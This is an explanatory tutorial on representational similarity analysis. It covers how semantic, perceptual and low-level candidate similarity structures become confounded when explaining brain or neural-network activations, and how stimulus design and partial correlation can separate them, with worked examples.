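# Deciding which similarity structure best explains a pattern of activations: partial correlation, variance partitioning and controlled stimuli

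## How one set of activations can fit several explanations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for studying how a brain region or a layer of an artificial neural network responds to a set of items. A researcher presents the items (photographs, sounds, words or sentences), records the response to each one, and measures the distances between the responses. The researcher then compares this pattern of distances, called the system's activation geometry, with the distances that a hypothesis predicts. For instance, if the responses follow meaning, a dog and a cat should evoke more similar activity than a dog and a bus.

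Several hypotheses often predict nearly the same distances. Dogs and cats are close in meaning, but they also share a body shape, and photographs of them tend to share curved edges and furry texture. A geometry that places dog near cat fits all of these explanations. This makes it hard to defend a content attribution, which is a claim that the activations represent one particular thing, such as category or shape.

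RSA was first developed for brain imaging. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced it because nobody knows which unit of a computer model corresponds to which neuron or voxel (a small block of tissue whose activity a brain scanner records). RSA compares distances between activity patterns, so it does not require this correspondence. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, a tutorial, illustrates the idea with Madison in Wisconsin and São Paulo in Brazil, which differ enormously in land area, though that alone does not mean that their layouts differ. Researchers now also use RSA on artificial networks, and *THINGSvision*, a software package for extracting network activations, includes it for comparing networks with one another.

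### From responses to a correlation

Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, showed 92 photographs of faces, bodies, animals, plants and manufactured objects to four people in a scanner. They recorded activity in 316 voxels of inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a region late in the brain's visual pathway, so each photograph produced a list of 316 numbers. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe such a list as a point in a space with one dimension for each recording channel. The 92 photographs therefore give 92 points.

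We then measure the distance between each pair of points, commonly as 1 minus the correlation between their two lists. This distance is 0 when the two responses rise and fall together across the voxels, 1 when they are unrelated, and 2 when they are exact opposites. It is unaffected by the overall level of activity. Another option is straight-line distance, which takes that level into account.

A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 92 photographs yield 4,186 distances. These distances fill a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a square table with the items along both sides and zeros on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself. The target matrix is the one a researcher wants to explain. A candidate structure is a second matrix, for the same items in the same order, whose distances come from a hypothesis.

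Finally, the researcher lists the distances in each matrix and correlates the two lists. A high correlation means that pairs the hypothesis places far apart also evoke very different activity. The same calculation can compare two brains. Kriegeskorte and colleagues had recordings from 674 single neurons in two monkeys that saw the same photographs as the human participants. The monkey and human matrices correlated at 0.49, although the monkey data came from electrodes and the human data from a scanner.

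R-squared is the share of the variation in the target distances that one or more candidates account for in a regression. With a single candidate, it is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25% of the variation.

A rank correlation compares only the order of the distances. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends it because a scanner may distort the sizes of distances in ways that no candidate predicts. The choice of rank correlation matters when a candidate contains only zeros and ones, because many of its distances are then tied. In a simulation with a known true geometry, Spearman's coefficient ranked two crude category candidates above the true one, while Kendall's tau-a, which gives no advantage to ties, ranked the true one first.

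The noise ceiling is the estimated best fit that any candidate could reach, given the noise in the target. Nili and colleagues get an upper bound by correlating each person's matrix with the average of everyone's matrices, and a lower bound by correlating it with the average of everyone else's. A candidate that correlates at 0.3 with the target is a poor account if the ceiling is 0.8, but a nearly complete one if the ceiling is 0.32.

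### Where the candidates come from

Semantic candidates express similarity of meaning. The simplest is a table with 0 for two items from the same category and 1 for two items from different ones. A richer version combines many category labels. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2016), in *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, asked 15 people to list the categories that each of 96 pictured objects belonged to, and asked a second group to check the lists. Merging near-duplicates left 114 category dimensions, such as "human", "mammal" and "animal", each with its own matrix of zeros and ones. Researchers can also ask people to rate how alike two things are in meaning, or measure the distance between two words' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from the contexts in which the words occur.

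Perceptual candidates describe how alike objects look. People can rate shapes directly, but a timed task avoids asking for their opinion. In *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen had volunteers look for one odd object among 15 copies of another. Searches took longer when the two objects looked more alike, so the researchers defined visual distance as 1 divided by the search time. They repeated the task with bare outlines and with patches of texture. A weighted mix of outline and texture distances correlated at 0.77 with the distances for the full pictures, against a noise ceiling of 0.82, so those two properties accounted for nearly everything the search task measured.

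Vision networks also supply perceptual candidates, though these can be less purely visual than they seem. *Recurrent connectivity supports higher-level visual and semantic object representations in the brain* takes its candidates from CORnet-S, a network whose four stages represent four successive areas of the visual system, and uses them alongside a separate model of what people know about objects. *Representation of Semantic Similarity in the Left Intraparietal Sulcus* contrasts two computer models of appearance. HMAX relies more exclusively on visual features, while the other model learned from images with category labels, so its upper layers also carry category information. If a late layer of a network trained this way fits a brain region, meaning may have contributed to the fit.

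In *Tutorial 3*, by Bossio, Butkus and van den Bosch, students compare how a face-selective brain region and the layers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, respond to 90 photographs, half of which contain faces. AlexNet's late layers also group the face photographs together. A good fit for one of those layers could therefore come from its detailed visual features or only from the division into faces and non-faces.

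Low-level candidates use simple statistics of the stimulus. For photographs, Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared raw pixels, blurred versions, black-and-white silhouettes, colour histograms and a model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Another common choice is contrast energy at each orientation. The researcher passes an image through filters that respond to edges at, say, four angles, then squares and sums the output of each filter. This gives four numbers per image, and the distance between two images is the distance between their sets of numbers.

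In controlled experiments, the distances can come straight from the design. The stimuli in *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* had a contrast of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. A stimulus at 0.9 has a distance of 1 from one at 0.7, 2 from one at 0.5 and 3 from one at 0.3. Orientation angles wrap around, so a pattern at 22.5 degrees is one step from both 67.5 and 157.5 degrees.

For words, the candidate similarity structure may be based on differences in length or frequency of use. "Cat" and "elephant" differ by five letters, regardless of their meanings. Word frequencies span such a wide range that researchers usually take their logarithms before subtracting.

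### Two sets of four items

Four items, dog, cat, bus and van, are enough to show how different explanations can fit the same activations. The category candidate assigns a distance of 0 to two animals or two vehicles and 1 to a mixed pair. The shape candidate assigns 0 to two four-legged bodies or two boxes on wheels, and 1 otherwise. The last column gives invented target distances, which stand in for those from a recording.

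| Pair | Category | Shape | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| dog, bus | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| dog, van | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| cat, bus | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| cat, van | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| bus, van | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The category candidate correlates with the target at 0.98, for an R-squared of 0.97. The shape candidate fits equally well, because its column is identical to the category column, with a correlation of exactly 1 between them. A researcher who tested only category might conclude that the system represents category without having ruled out shape. Shape is a confound here, a property that varies with the hypothesised one and could produce the same result. No statistical method can separate the two candidates, and neither can more recordings or a quieter scanner, because the columns do not differ.

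Now take snake, rope, tortoise and helmet. Snake and tortoise are animals, while rope and helmet are not. Snake and rope are long and thin, while tortoise and helmet are domed. (Proklova and colleagues used the snake and the rope as one of their matched pairs.)

| Pair | Category | Shape | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| snake, rope | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| snake, tortoise | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| snake, helmet | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
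| rope, tortoise | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| rope, helmet | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| tortoise, helmet | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Each candidate column has a mean of 2/3. Once the mean is subtracted from every entry, the row-by-row products of the two columns add up to −2/3, and the squares in each column add up to 4/3. The correlation between the candidates is therefore (−2/3) / (4/3) = −0.5. The candidates now make different predictions, and this invented target fits category better, with a correlation of 0.89 for category and −0.11 for shape.

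The correlation between the candidates is negative rather than zero because the set has only one item for each combination of category and shape, so two items that match in one always differ in the other. This effect shrinks as the set grows. In *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding*, which used 256 stimuli, the four low-level candidates correlated with one another at only about −0.01.

### The same problem in real recordings

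Most experiments fall between the two toy sets, with candidates that partly overlap. For the photographs that Kriegeskorte and colleagues used, the main division in IT cortex was between animate and inanimate things, and faces and bodies formed separate groups among the animate ones. The researchers ranked all the distances and found that pairs crossing the animate–inanimate boundary were on average 36 percentile points further apart than other pairs in IT cortex, but at most 7 points further apart in early visual cortex. None of the low-level candidates reproduced the grouping, which is fair evidence against pixels and silhouettes. It is weaker evidence for meaning, since animals may share more complicated visual features that those candidates miss. The matrices for early visual cortex and IT cortex also correlated at 0.38, so the IT distances partly reflected appearance.

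Recordings from monkeys have supported a rival reading. In *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure of Visual Object Representations* (2013), Baldassi and colleagues clustered the responses of IT neurons without using category labels. Animate and inanimate objects were spread evenly over the two main branches, and most of the smaller clusters were mixed. A classifier trained with category labels could still separate animate from inanimate objects better than chance. The researchers attributed this to a few compact groups, such as faces and four-limbed animals, rather than to a general division between living and non-living things.

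Jozwik and colleagues compared the two explanations directly. Besides the 114 category dimensions, they collected 120 visual ones, including "eye", "tail", "handle", "circular" and "green". Both sets explained a significant part of the geometry in human IT cortex, with no significant difference between them, and combining them did not do significantly better than using one alone. The fit to the brain apparently came from what the categories and features have in common. The choice of pictures does not fully account for this tie. When other volunteers arranged the same 96 pictures by similarity, the category dimensions explained their arrangements significantly better than the visual ones, so the two sets differed enough on these pictures for a difference to show.

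The same problem arises with artificial networks. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that a network that names objects accurately might have layers that respond to shape rather than category, since the two usually go together in natural images. Similarly, a layer that seems to arrange sentences by topic might be arranging them by length, if sentences on one topic tend to be longer.

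A significant correlation for a single candidate is therefore weak evidence that it is the best explanation. Nili and colleagues call it a very low bar, because many candidates will explain some part of almost any geometry. Even if one candidate clearly fits best, the activity may not represent what that candidate describes. In *Representational models*, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte also require that other brain regions use the information. But the first problem is to work out which candidate best explains the geometry when meaning, appearance and simple statistics all correlate with the target matrix.

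## Choosing stimuli that pull the explanations apart

No analysis can separate candidates that are identical for the chosen items, as category and shape are for dog, cat, bus and van. Candidates that are nearly identical are hard to separate. When two candidates correlate at 0.9, only 19% of the variation in each is not shared with the other. If a regression then estimates a weight for each, the standard errors are about 2.3 times as large as they would be for uncorrelated candidates, and making up the lost precision would take about five times as much data. Choosing different items is usually easier, so this step comes before any statistics.

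### Natural photographs link appearance to category

Even a large random sample of photographs keeps the associations that exist in the world. Henderson, Tarr and Wehbe (2023), in *Low-level tuning biases in higher visual cortex reflect the semantic informativeness*, measured some of these associations in 50,000 photographs of everyday scenes. They passed each photograph through filters for 12 edge orientations and 8 spatial frequencies (a measure of how fine the pattern of light and dark is), which gave 96 features. They then correlated each feature with the presence of eight categories, such as faces, buildings and animate things, while holding the other seven categories constant.

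Buildings were associated with horizontal edges and, more strongly, with vertical ones. Faces, animate things and small objects were associated with diagonals. Outdoor scenes had more fine detail, while faces and animals had more coarse structure. Adding photographs from the same source would only make the estimates of these associations more precise.

*Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* cites evidence that people can also use such cues to tell animals from inanimate objects, performing better than chance when only some low- and mid-level features are available. Henderson and colleagues also examined brain recordings from eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 scenes. Regions that respond most to a category were also tuned to the simple features that go with it, and this tuning remained after the researchers subtracted the part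 of the response that category labels could predict. With natural photographs, then, the geometry in a region that responds most to buildings could come from buildings, from vertical edges or from both.

### Matched pairs

One remedy is to pair every item in one category with a similar-looking item from the other. Proklova and colleagues chose eight animals, which had four rough shapes between them, and paired them with eight inanimate objects of the same shapes. They used four photographs of each animal and object, 64 in all, converted them to greyscale and equalised their brightness and contrast. They scanned 18 people and excluded one for moving too much.

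Their visual search task also served as a check on the matching. Within a shape group, volunteers took about as long to find an object among copies of one from the same category as among copies of one from the other category. For instance, a snail should be about as hard to find among snakes as among ropes.

The researchers had used ordinary, unmatched pictures to locate brain regions that respond more to animals or more to inanimate objects. These regions showed the same preferences when tested with the matched pictures. The preference was significant for six of the eight pairs, narrowly missed significance for a ladybug and a computer mouse (p = 0.052), and was absent for a snail and a bun. The researchers speculated that this last result arose because people often see empty snail shells. Results for each pair are worth reporting because one or two odd items could produce an average effect.

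Proklova and colleagues then moved a small sphere of 100 voxels through the brain and, at each position, used visual distance and category together to predict the distances between responses. Visual distance was a significant predictor in about 52,000 cubic millimetres of tissue, and category in about 7,900. The category effect remained when the researchers entered outline and texture as separate predictors. Category therefore predicted some distances that the search times could not. The volumes depend on the significance threshold, so they do not show that vision matters six or seven times as much as category.

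Matching restricts the choice of items. Few animals resemble a rope, and those that do are atypical, so a result for snakes may not hold for dogs.

### Crossed factors

A crossed design includes every combination of the properties under study, in equal numbers. For a language model, crossing topic with length would mean writing both short and long sentences on every topic.

He, Hung and Cheung (2020), in *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency*, crossed three properties: animal or tool, round or elongated, and coarse or fine detail. They collected 16 photographs of each of 16 animals and 16 tools, and filtered them to keep only the coarse or only the fine detail. Each of their 20 participants saw four items in each of the eight combinations.

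To check that the animals and tools looked alike overall, the researchers computed a "gist" description of every image. They applied filters at eight orientations and four spatial frequencies, divided each of the 32 outputs into a 4 × 4 grid, and averaged the energy in each square, which gave 512 numbers per image. Round and elongated items differed clearly in gist, as intended. Among items of the same shape, an animal and a tool were on average about as different in gist as two animals or two tools, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.92 in four comparisons.

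He and colleagues tested nine candidates. Three described category, shape and spatial frequency. The other six were one-sided versions, such as an animal candidate in which animals are close together but tools are as far from one another as they are from animals. In four regions that prefer animals, the animal candidate fitted best, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.42. In two regions that prefer tools, the tool candidate had correlations of 0.17 to 0.21, but its lead over several others was not significant. The result was clearer in a second experiment with 20 new participants, where the animal and tool candidates each fitted better than all eight others in their own regions.

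Crossing category with shape does not separate the animal candidate, in which only animals are similar to each other, from the full category candidate, in which tools are also similar to each other. With 16 animals and 16 tools, the two candidates correlate at 0.58 and differ only on the 120 pairs of tools among the 496 pairs. The conclusion that a region represents animals alone therefore depends on how different its activation patterns for the tools are from one another.

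Filtering also introduced a confound. He and colleagues had used a pilot study with 11 people to adjust the contrast of the images so that coarse and fine ones would be equally visible. In the scanner, participants still responded faster and more accurately to the coarse images, and the fine-detail candidate correlated with activity across much of the brain. The researchers suggested that the difference in difficulty might explain this widespread correlation. In the second experiment, performance did not differ, and the same candidate correlated only with activity in the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain.

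Another cost is size. Each additional two-level property doubles the number of combinations, so five properties need 32.

### Why crossed candidates still correlate slightly

The snake, rope, tortoise and helmet set was perfectly crossed, yet its candidates correlated at −0.5. The general case follows from counting pairs.

Suppose a design crosses two categories with two shapes and has m items in each of the four cells. Pick any item. Of the remaining 4m − 1 items:

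- m − 1 have the same category and the same shape;
- m have the same category but a different shape;
- m have the same shape but a different category;
- m differ in both.

Each candidate assigns a distance of 1 to 2m of these 4m − 1 pairs, and both assign 1 to the last m. The mean of each candidate is therefore 2m/(4m − 1), and the other quantities are:

covariance = m/(4m − 1) − [2m/(4m − 1)]² = −m/(4m − 1)²

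variance of each candidate = 2m(2m − 1)/(4m − 1)²

correlation = covariance / variance = **−1/(2(2m − 1))**

| Items per cell (m) | Total items | Correlation between candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 8 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 20 | −0.06 |
| 8 | 32 | −0.03 |

The correlation is negative because it excludes the diagonal of the matrix. An item paired with itself matches in both properties, so including those pairs would make the four groups above equal in size and the correlation exactly zero.

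In a small set, the negative correlation between the candidates can mislead. With one item per cell, a target that follows category perfectly will correlate at −0.5 with shape, which could look as if the system gives similar shapes dissimilar activations. A target that is an equal sum of the two candidates will correlate at only 0.5 with each, compared with 0.71 if the candidates were uncorrelated. With five items per cell, this correlation rises to 0.69.

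The same counting works for other designs. In He and colleagues' experiment, each participant saw 32 items, with eight in each cell when any two of the three properties are crossed, so the candidates for any two properties correlate at about −0.03. Proklova and colleagues used 16 objects in four shape groups, with two objects in each combination of shape and category, so an all-or-nothing shape candidate would correlate with the category candidate at −0.13.

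### Objects that look like animals

Matching removes most of the difference in appearance. A more direct test includes items for which appearance and category predict opposite results. In *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) built nine sets, each with an animal, an ordinary object, and a version of that object shaped like the animal, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. An animacy candidate groups the cow-shaped mug with the ordinary mug, while an appearance candidate groups it with the cow.

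The researchers scanned 17 people and analysed data from 16. In some runs participants judged whether each image showed a living animal, and in others whether it looked like one. The researchers focused on ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a large area on the underside of the brain that responds to objects. Appearance fitted the geometry there significantly better than animacy did, even when participants were judging whether the image showed a living animal. In the rear part only appearance correlated significantly with the geometry, while in the front part both did.

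People's own similarity judgments favoured animacy, with a correlation of 0.66 against 0.41 for appearance. The final layers of two image-recognition networks favoured it more strongly still:

| Target | Animacy | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Human similarity judgments | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

A set of mostly ordinary animals and objects could have hidden this difference between brains and networks, because the two candidates make the same predictions for such items.

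Bracci and colleagues report a correlation of 0.07 between their candidates, and counting pairs confirms it. Each candidate assigns a distance of 1 to 162 of the 351 pairs. Both do so for 81 pairs, slightly more than the 75 expected by chance. Even with this low correlation, some results may not separate the candidates, because both place the animals far from the ordinary objects. A target that made only this distinction, with the lookalikes equally close to both groups, would correlate at 0.59 with each candidate.

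Bracci and colleagues recognised this possibility and tested whether responses to two animals, or to two lookalikes, were more similar than responses to an animal and a lookalike. In the front part of the area they were more similar, so that part did distinguish animals from lookalikes, though less sharply than it distinguished either group from ordinary objects. In the rear part, the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

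Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, used scalp electrodes to follow the brain's response over time. Early responses to objects that look like animals closely resembled responses to animals, while signs of what the objects really were came later and were weaker. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, produced the same bias in networks by training them explicitly on animal-shaped objects. The other training schedules they tried did not produce it, so the bias depends on how a network is trained.

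Conflicting items tend to be strange, which has side effects. Participants responded more slowly to the lookalikes in both tasks, and the lookalikes evoked more activity than either animals or ordinary objects. In raw pixels, a cow mug is also closer to an ordinary mug than to a cow, so the set did not remove every low-level difference.

### Searching a large bank of images

Some properties are difficult to cross by hand. *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* lists five that usually go together: being alive, looking like an animal, being able to move, having agency and being unpredictable. Finding equal numbers of items for all 32 combinations would be very hard. A computer can instead search for a set of items in which the candidates correlate weakly.

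The researcher first measures every candidate property for every image in the bank. A program then draws a random subset of the required size, builds the candidate matrices and records the largest correlation between any two of them. It repeats this many times and keeps the subset whose largest correlation is lowest. Groen and colleagues used this kind of random sampling to choose 30 scene categories. An evolutionary algorithm instead keeps the better subsets, swaps some of their items and tests them again.

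Suppose a bank has 500 animals, 90% of them with curved outlines, and 500 vehicles, 90% of them boxy. Across the whole bank, the category and shape candidates correlate at 0.64. A search can find a subset with a much lower correlation, but the bank has only 50 boxy animals and 50 curved vehicles, so the largest perfectly crossed subset has 200 pictures. In that subset the candidates correlate at −0.005, but these unusual pictures make up half of it, compared with a tenth of the bank.

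The search for stimuli should use only the candidate similarity structures, not the responses to be explained, because otherwise it could select items that favour one of the candidates. If a program searches thousands of subsets for a low correlation between two sets of noisy ratings, it will partly select items whose noise happens to lower the correlation. Asking a second group to rate the chosen items shows whether the correlation is really low.

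### Making images on which models disagree

When the rival explanations are computer models, a researcher can create the images instead of searching for them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, did this for models that recognise handwritten digits. They began with random noise and changed the pixels step by step until one model saw, say, a 7 and another saw a 3. Their score for an image was the smallest of four numbers:

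- model A's probability that the image contains a 7;
- 1 minus model A's probability that it contains a 3;
- model B's probability that it contains a 3;
- 1 minus model B's probability that it contains a 7.

If model A gives 0.95 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, and model B gives 0.90 for a 3 and 0.20 for a 7, the score is 0.80. The researchers looked for scores of at least 0.75. Human viewers cannot agree with both models about such an image, so their answers must count against at least one.

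The researchers compared nine models using thirty people's judgments of 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. In a second experiment, they used judgments from 60 people to compare seven models of small colour photographs. The best model of digits learns what images of each digit tend to look like, and the best model of photographs combines this kind of learning with ordinary classification, but neither reached the noise ceiling.

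That method compares the labels that models give to images. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, extended it to distances. They adjusted computer-generated faces until six networks, which had the same architecture but different training, predicted different patterns of distances between the faces. Ninety people then arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked. Thirty saw randomly generated faces, 30 saw pairs that covered a wide range of similarity, and 30 saw the optimised faces.

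Neither of the first two sets showed which network was best, even though people's judgments of the wide-range set were very reliable and every network came close to the noise ceiling on it. With the optimised faces, one network, trained to recover the shape, texture, pose and lighting behind an image, predicted the judgments significantly better than the other five. A second optimised set gave the same result.

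This approach needs models that can process any new image. The gradient-based version also requires calculating how a small change to the image would alter each model's output. A table of human ratings for a fixed set of objects allows neither, so the method is better suited to comparing networks than to comparing meaning with appearance.

### Features that nobody measured

All of these designs control only the properties that the researcher thought to measure. Proklova and colleagues acknowledge that a snake and a rope must differ visually, or nobody could tell them apart. They think it unlikely that any one feature consistently separated their animals from their objects, and their search task should detect most such features. But they could not rule out features such as eyes, which may matter only once a viewer has recognised an animal.

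Bracci and colleagues' results make this worry more serious. Their lookalikes often had animal features such as eyes and limbs, and the brain grouped them largely with animals. Some of the category effect that Proklova and colleagues found might therefore come from small features of animals that remained after the images were matched on outline and texture. The front part of the area also separated animals from lookalikes, which suggests that category contributes something, but a cow mug doesn't look exactly like a cow, so appearance could also explain this separation. Together, the two experiments support a large role for appearance and a smaller, less certain one for category.

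*Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* reports that brain responses seemed to follow a gradual scale of animacy, from less to more human-like animals, but that the scale reflected how much the animals looked like human faces and bodies. Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019), however, in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, separated how easily an animal's appearance identifies it as an animal from how much people regard it as an agent. Each explained a part of the scale that the other did not. Whether a researcher finds an effect beyond appearance seems to depend on which other property they measure.

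Artificial networks may use features that people would not think to check. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte give the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners tend to photograph pets with phones while professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Matching the animals' shapes would not remove this clue.

### Whether results carry over to natural input

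An artificial stimulus set may also favour a candidate that does poorly on ordinary input. In the digit experiment, the winning model predicted people's answers to ordinary digits less well than the classifiers it beat overall. A different network also came first among the models of colour photographs when the researchers considered only natural images.

*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) tested this more thoroughly, with 864 participants and the same six kinds of network. The study used random and optimised sets of three kinds of face: computer-generated faces seen from the front, computer-generated faces at varying angles, and photorealistic faces. Randomly chosen frontal faces showed no significant difference between any two networks. Optimised sets revealed differences, but within each kind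 of face the networks ranked in much the same order as with random sets.

The best-performing network did change with the kind of face. The network that recovers shape and lighting was among the best on computer-generated faces, the kind it was trained on. On photorealistic faces, a network trained to identify people in real photographs did best overall. When the researchers pooled all the conditions, these two networks and one trained to name objects outperformed the rest and did not differ significantly from one another.

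This is a good reason to test more than one kind of stimulus, but not to return to natural images alone. Networks trained on similar photographs often make similar predictions about new ones, even if they work differently. It is reasonable to use a controlled set to separate the candidates and a natural set to check whether the best one still does well. Randomly chosen faces also separated some of the networks once pose or realism varied, so varying the stimuli more can help even without optimisation.

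### Checks before collecting data

Most of the problems above are visible in the stimuli themselves, before anyone enters a scanner or runs a network.

- Build every candidate matrix for the final items and correlate each pair of candidates. Include simple properties such as contrast or sentence length, even if they are not part of the hypothesis. If participants see different selections, repeat this for each selection.
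- Predict each candidate from all the others together. Two uncorrelated candidates that each correlate at 0.6 with a third will jointly predict 72% of it, which the separate correlations do not make obvious.
- List the pairs of items on which the candidates disagree most. If there are only a few, or if they all involve the same odd item, the result will depend on them.
- Train a simple classifier to predict category from low-level features, and test it on items that it has not seen. Success means that the matching is incomplete. Failure is weaker evidence, especially with few items, and a non-significant difference in average distance does not show that two groups are equal.
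- Try the task on a few people and compare speed and accuracy across conditions. As He and colleagues found, a pilot may still miss a difference that appears in the main experiment, so record performance there too.
- Simulate responses from each candidate, add realistic noise and run the planned analysis. In the face experiment, Golan and colleagues found that their optimised set identified the correct network more often than the random or wide-range set, particularly when the simulated data were noisy.

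## Partial correlation: holding one explanation fixed

Careful stimulus choice reduces the correlation between candidate structures but rarely removes it, and many researchers work with recordings that someone else made for another purpose. Partial correlation adjusts for the remaining overlap statistically. It measures the correlation left between two variables after removing what each shares linearly with a third. Applied to distances, it tests whether pairs of items that differ more in meaning also evoke more different activity than their difference in appearance would predict.

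### The calculation

Suppose a target matrix correlates at 0.50 with a semantic candidate and at 0.45 with a perceptual one, and the two candidates correlate at 0.60. Call the target T, the semantic candidate S and the perceptual candidate P. The partial correlation between T and S, controlling for P, is:

partial correlation = (r_TS − r_TP × r_SP) / √[(1 − r_TP²)(1 − r_SP²)]

= (0.50 − 0.45 × 0.60) / √[(1 − 0.45²)(1 − 0.60²)] = 0.23 / 0.714 = **0.32**

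Exchanging the two candidates gives the partial correlation for the perceptual one:

(0.45 − 0.50 × 0.60) / √[(1 − 0.50²)(1 − 0.60²)] = 0.15 / 0.693 = **0.22**

If appearance were the only linear connection between the target and the semantic candidate, their correlation would be 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27. The observed correlation is 0.23 higher. If it had been exactly 0.27, the partial correlation would be zero, even though a correlation of 0.27 might look respectable on its own.

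Regression gives the same answer. Rescale all three lists of distances to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of the target from appearance is then 0.45 × P, and the best prediction of the semantic candidate is 0.60 × P. Subtracting these predictions leaves two lists of residuals:

- T − 0.45P, with a variance of 1 − 0.45² = 0.7975;
- S − 0.60P, with a variance of 1 − 0.60² = 0.64.

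Their covariance is 0.50 − 0.27 − 0.27 + 0.27 = 0.23, so their correlation is 0.23 / √(0.7975 × 0.64) = 0.32, as before.

Controlling for a candidate can also raise a correlation. For the snake, rope, tortoise and helmet, the correlation between shape and the invented target is −0.11, but it rises to 0.85 after controlling for category. Among the four pairs from different categories, the two that differ in shape have target distances of 0.9 and 0.8, while the two that share a shape have distances of 0.7 and 0.6. This effect does not appear in the simple correlation because both same-category pairs differ in shape but have small target distances. For the dog, cat, bus and van, the formula gives zero divided by zero because the candidates are identical.

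With only two candidates, controlling each for the other never changes which has the larger correlation with the target, ignoring signs. Each squared partial correlation equals (R² − r²) / (1 − r²), where R² is the fit of both candidates together and r is the other candidate's correlation with the target. This value is larger when r² is smaller, so the candidate that fits better alone also has the larger partial correlation. With three or more candidates, the order can change. Even with two, partial correlation is useful for testing whether each candidate still correlates with the target when the other is held fixed.

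### Removing the control from one side

The semipartial correlation removes the control from the candidate but leaves the target as it was:

semipartial correlation = (r_TS − r_TP × r_SP) / √(1 − r_SP²) = 0.23 / 0.80 = 0.29

For the perceptual candidate it is 0.15 / 0.80 = 0.19. A semipartial correlation is never larger in absolute value than the corresponding partial correlation, and the two are nearly equal when the control explains little of the target.

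The squared semipartial correlation, 0.083, is the increase in R-squared when the semantic candidate joins a regression that already contains the perceptual one. The squared partial correlation, 0.104, is that increase divided by the 79.75% of the target's variation that the perceptual candidate leaves unexplained. *partR2*, which describes a software package for dividing up explained variance, warns that the two quantities differ.

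If the partial correlation for meaning is 0.32, meaning accounts for about 10% of the variance that appearance leaves unexplained, not 10% of all the variance in the geometry. Likewise, the squared partial correlation for appearance is a share of the variance that meaning leaves unexplained. A researcher cannot add the two squared values because they are shares of different quantities.

### Ranks and several controls

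For a rank-based version, the researcher computes the three Spearman correlations, which use the ranks of the distances in each matrix, and puts them into the same formula. Regressing the original distances first and then ranking the residuals can give a different number.

With several controls, the researcher regresses both the target and the candidate on all of them together and correlates the residuals. Suppose the example also has a contrast candidate, which correlates at 0.40 with the target, 0.40 with the semantic candidate and 0.30 with the perceptual one. The formula can then run in two rounds. Controlling for appearance gives these correlations:

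- target and semantic candidate: 0.32;
- target and contrast: 0.31;
- semantic candidate and contrast: 0.29.

Putting these three numbers back into the formula gives (0.322 − 0.311 × 0.288) / √[(1 − 0.311²)(1 − 0.288²)] = 0.26. Controlling for contrast first and then appearance gives the same result. For a long list of controls, software usually inverts the full correlation matrix instead. If d_ij is an entry of the inverse, the partial correlation between variables i and j, controlling for all the others, is −d_ij / √(d_ii × d_jj).

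Each added control also leaves less variation in the candidate to test. Controlling for appearance alone leaves 64% of the semantic candidate's variation, and controlling for both appearance and contrast leaves 59%.

### Removing a property from the activations

Some researchers remove the rival explanation before they compute distances. This residual method is common in studies that predict brain activity directly from a network's activations. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), a survey of such studies, lists it and variance partitioning as the two main ways to work out what different features contribute.

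Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, used the method to investigate why language models predict brain activity so well. They had recordings of six people who read and listened to the same stories in a scanner, which captured their brain activity about every two seconds. The researchers tested three models trained on text and two trained on speech. Their procedure was as follows:

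1. Measure a simple property of the story during each scan, such as the number of letters.
2. Predict each of the model's activations from that property. The researchers used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It minimises ‖W − Lθ‖² + λ‖θ‖², where W holds the activations, L the property, θ the weights and λ the strength of the penalty.
3. Subtract the predictions, leaving the residuals W − Lθ.
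4. Train a second regression to predict brain activity from the residuals, test it on new scans, and compare its accuracy with that of the original activations.

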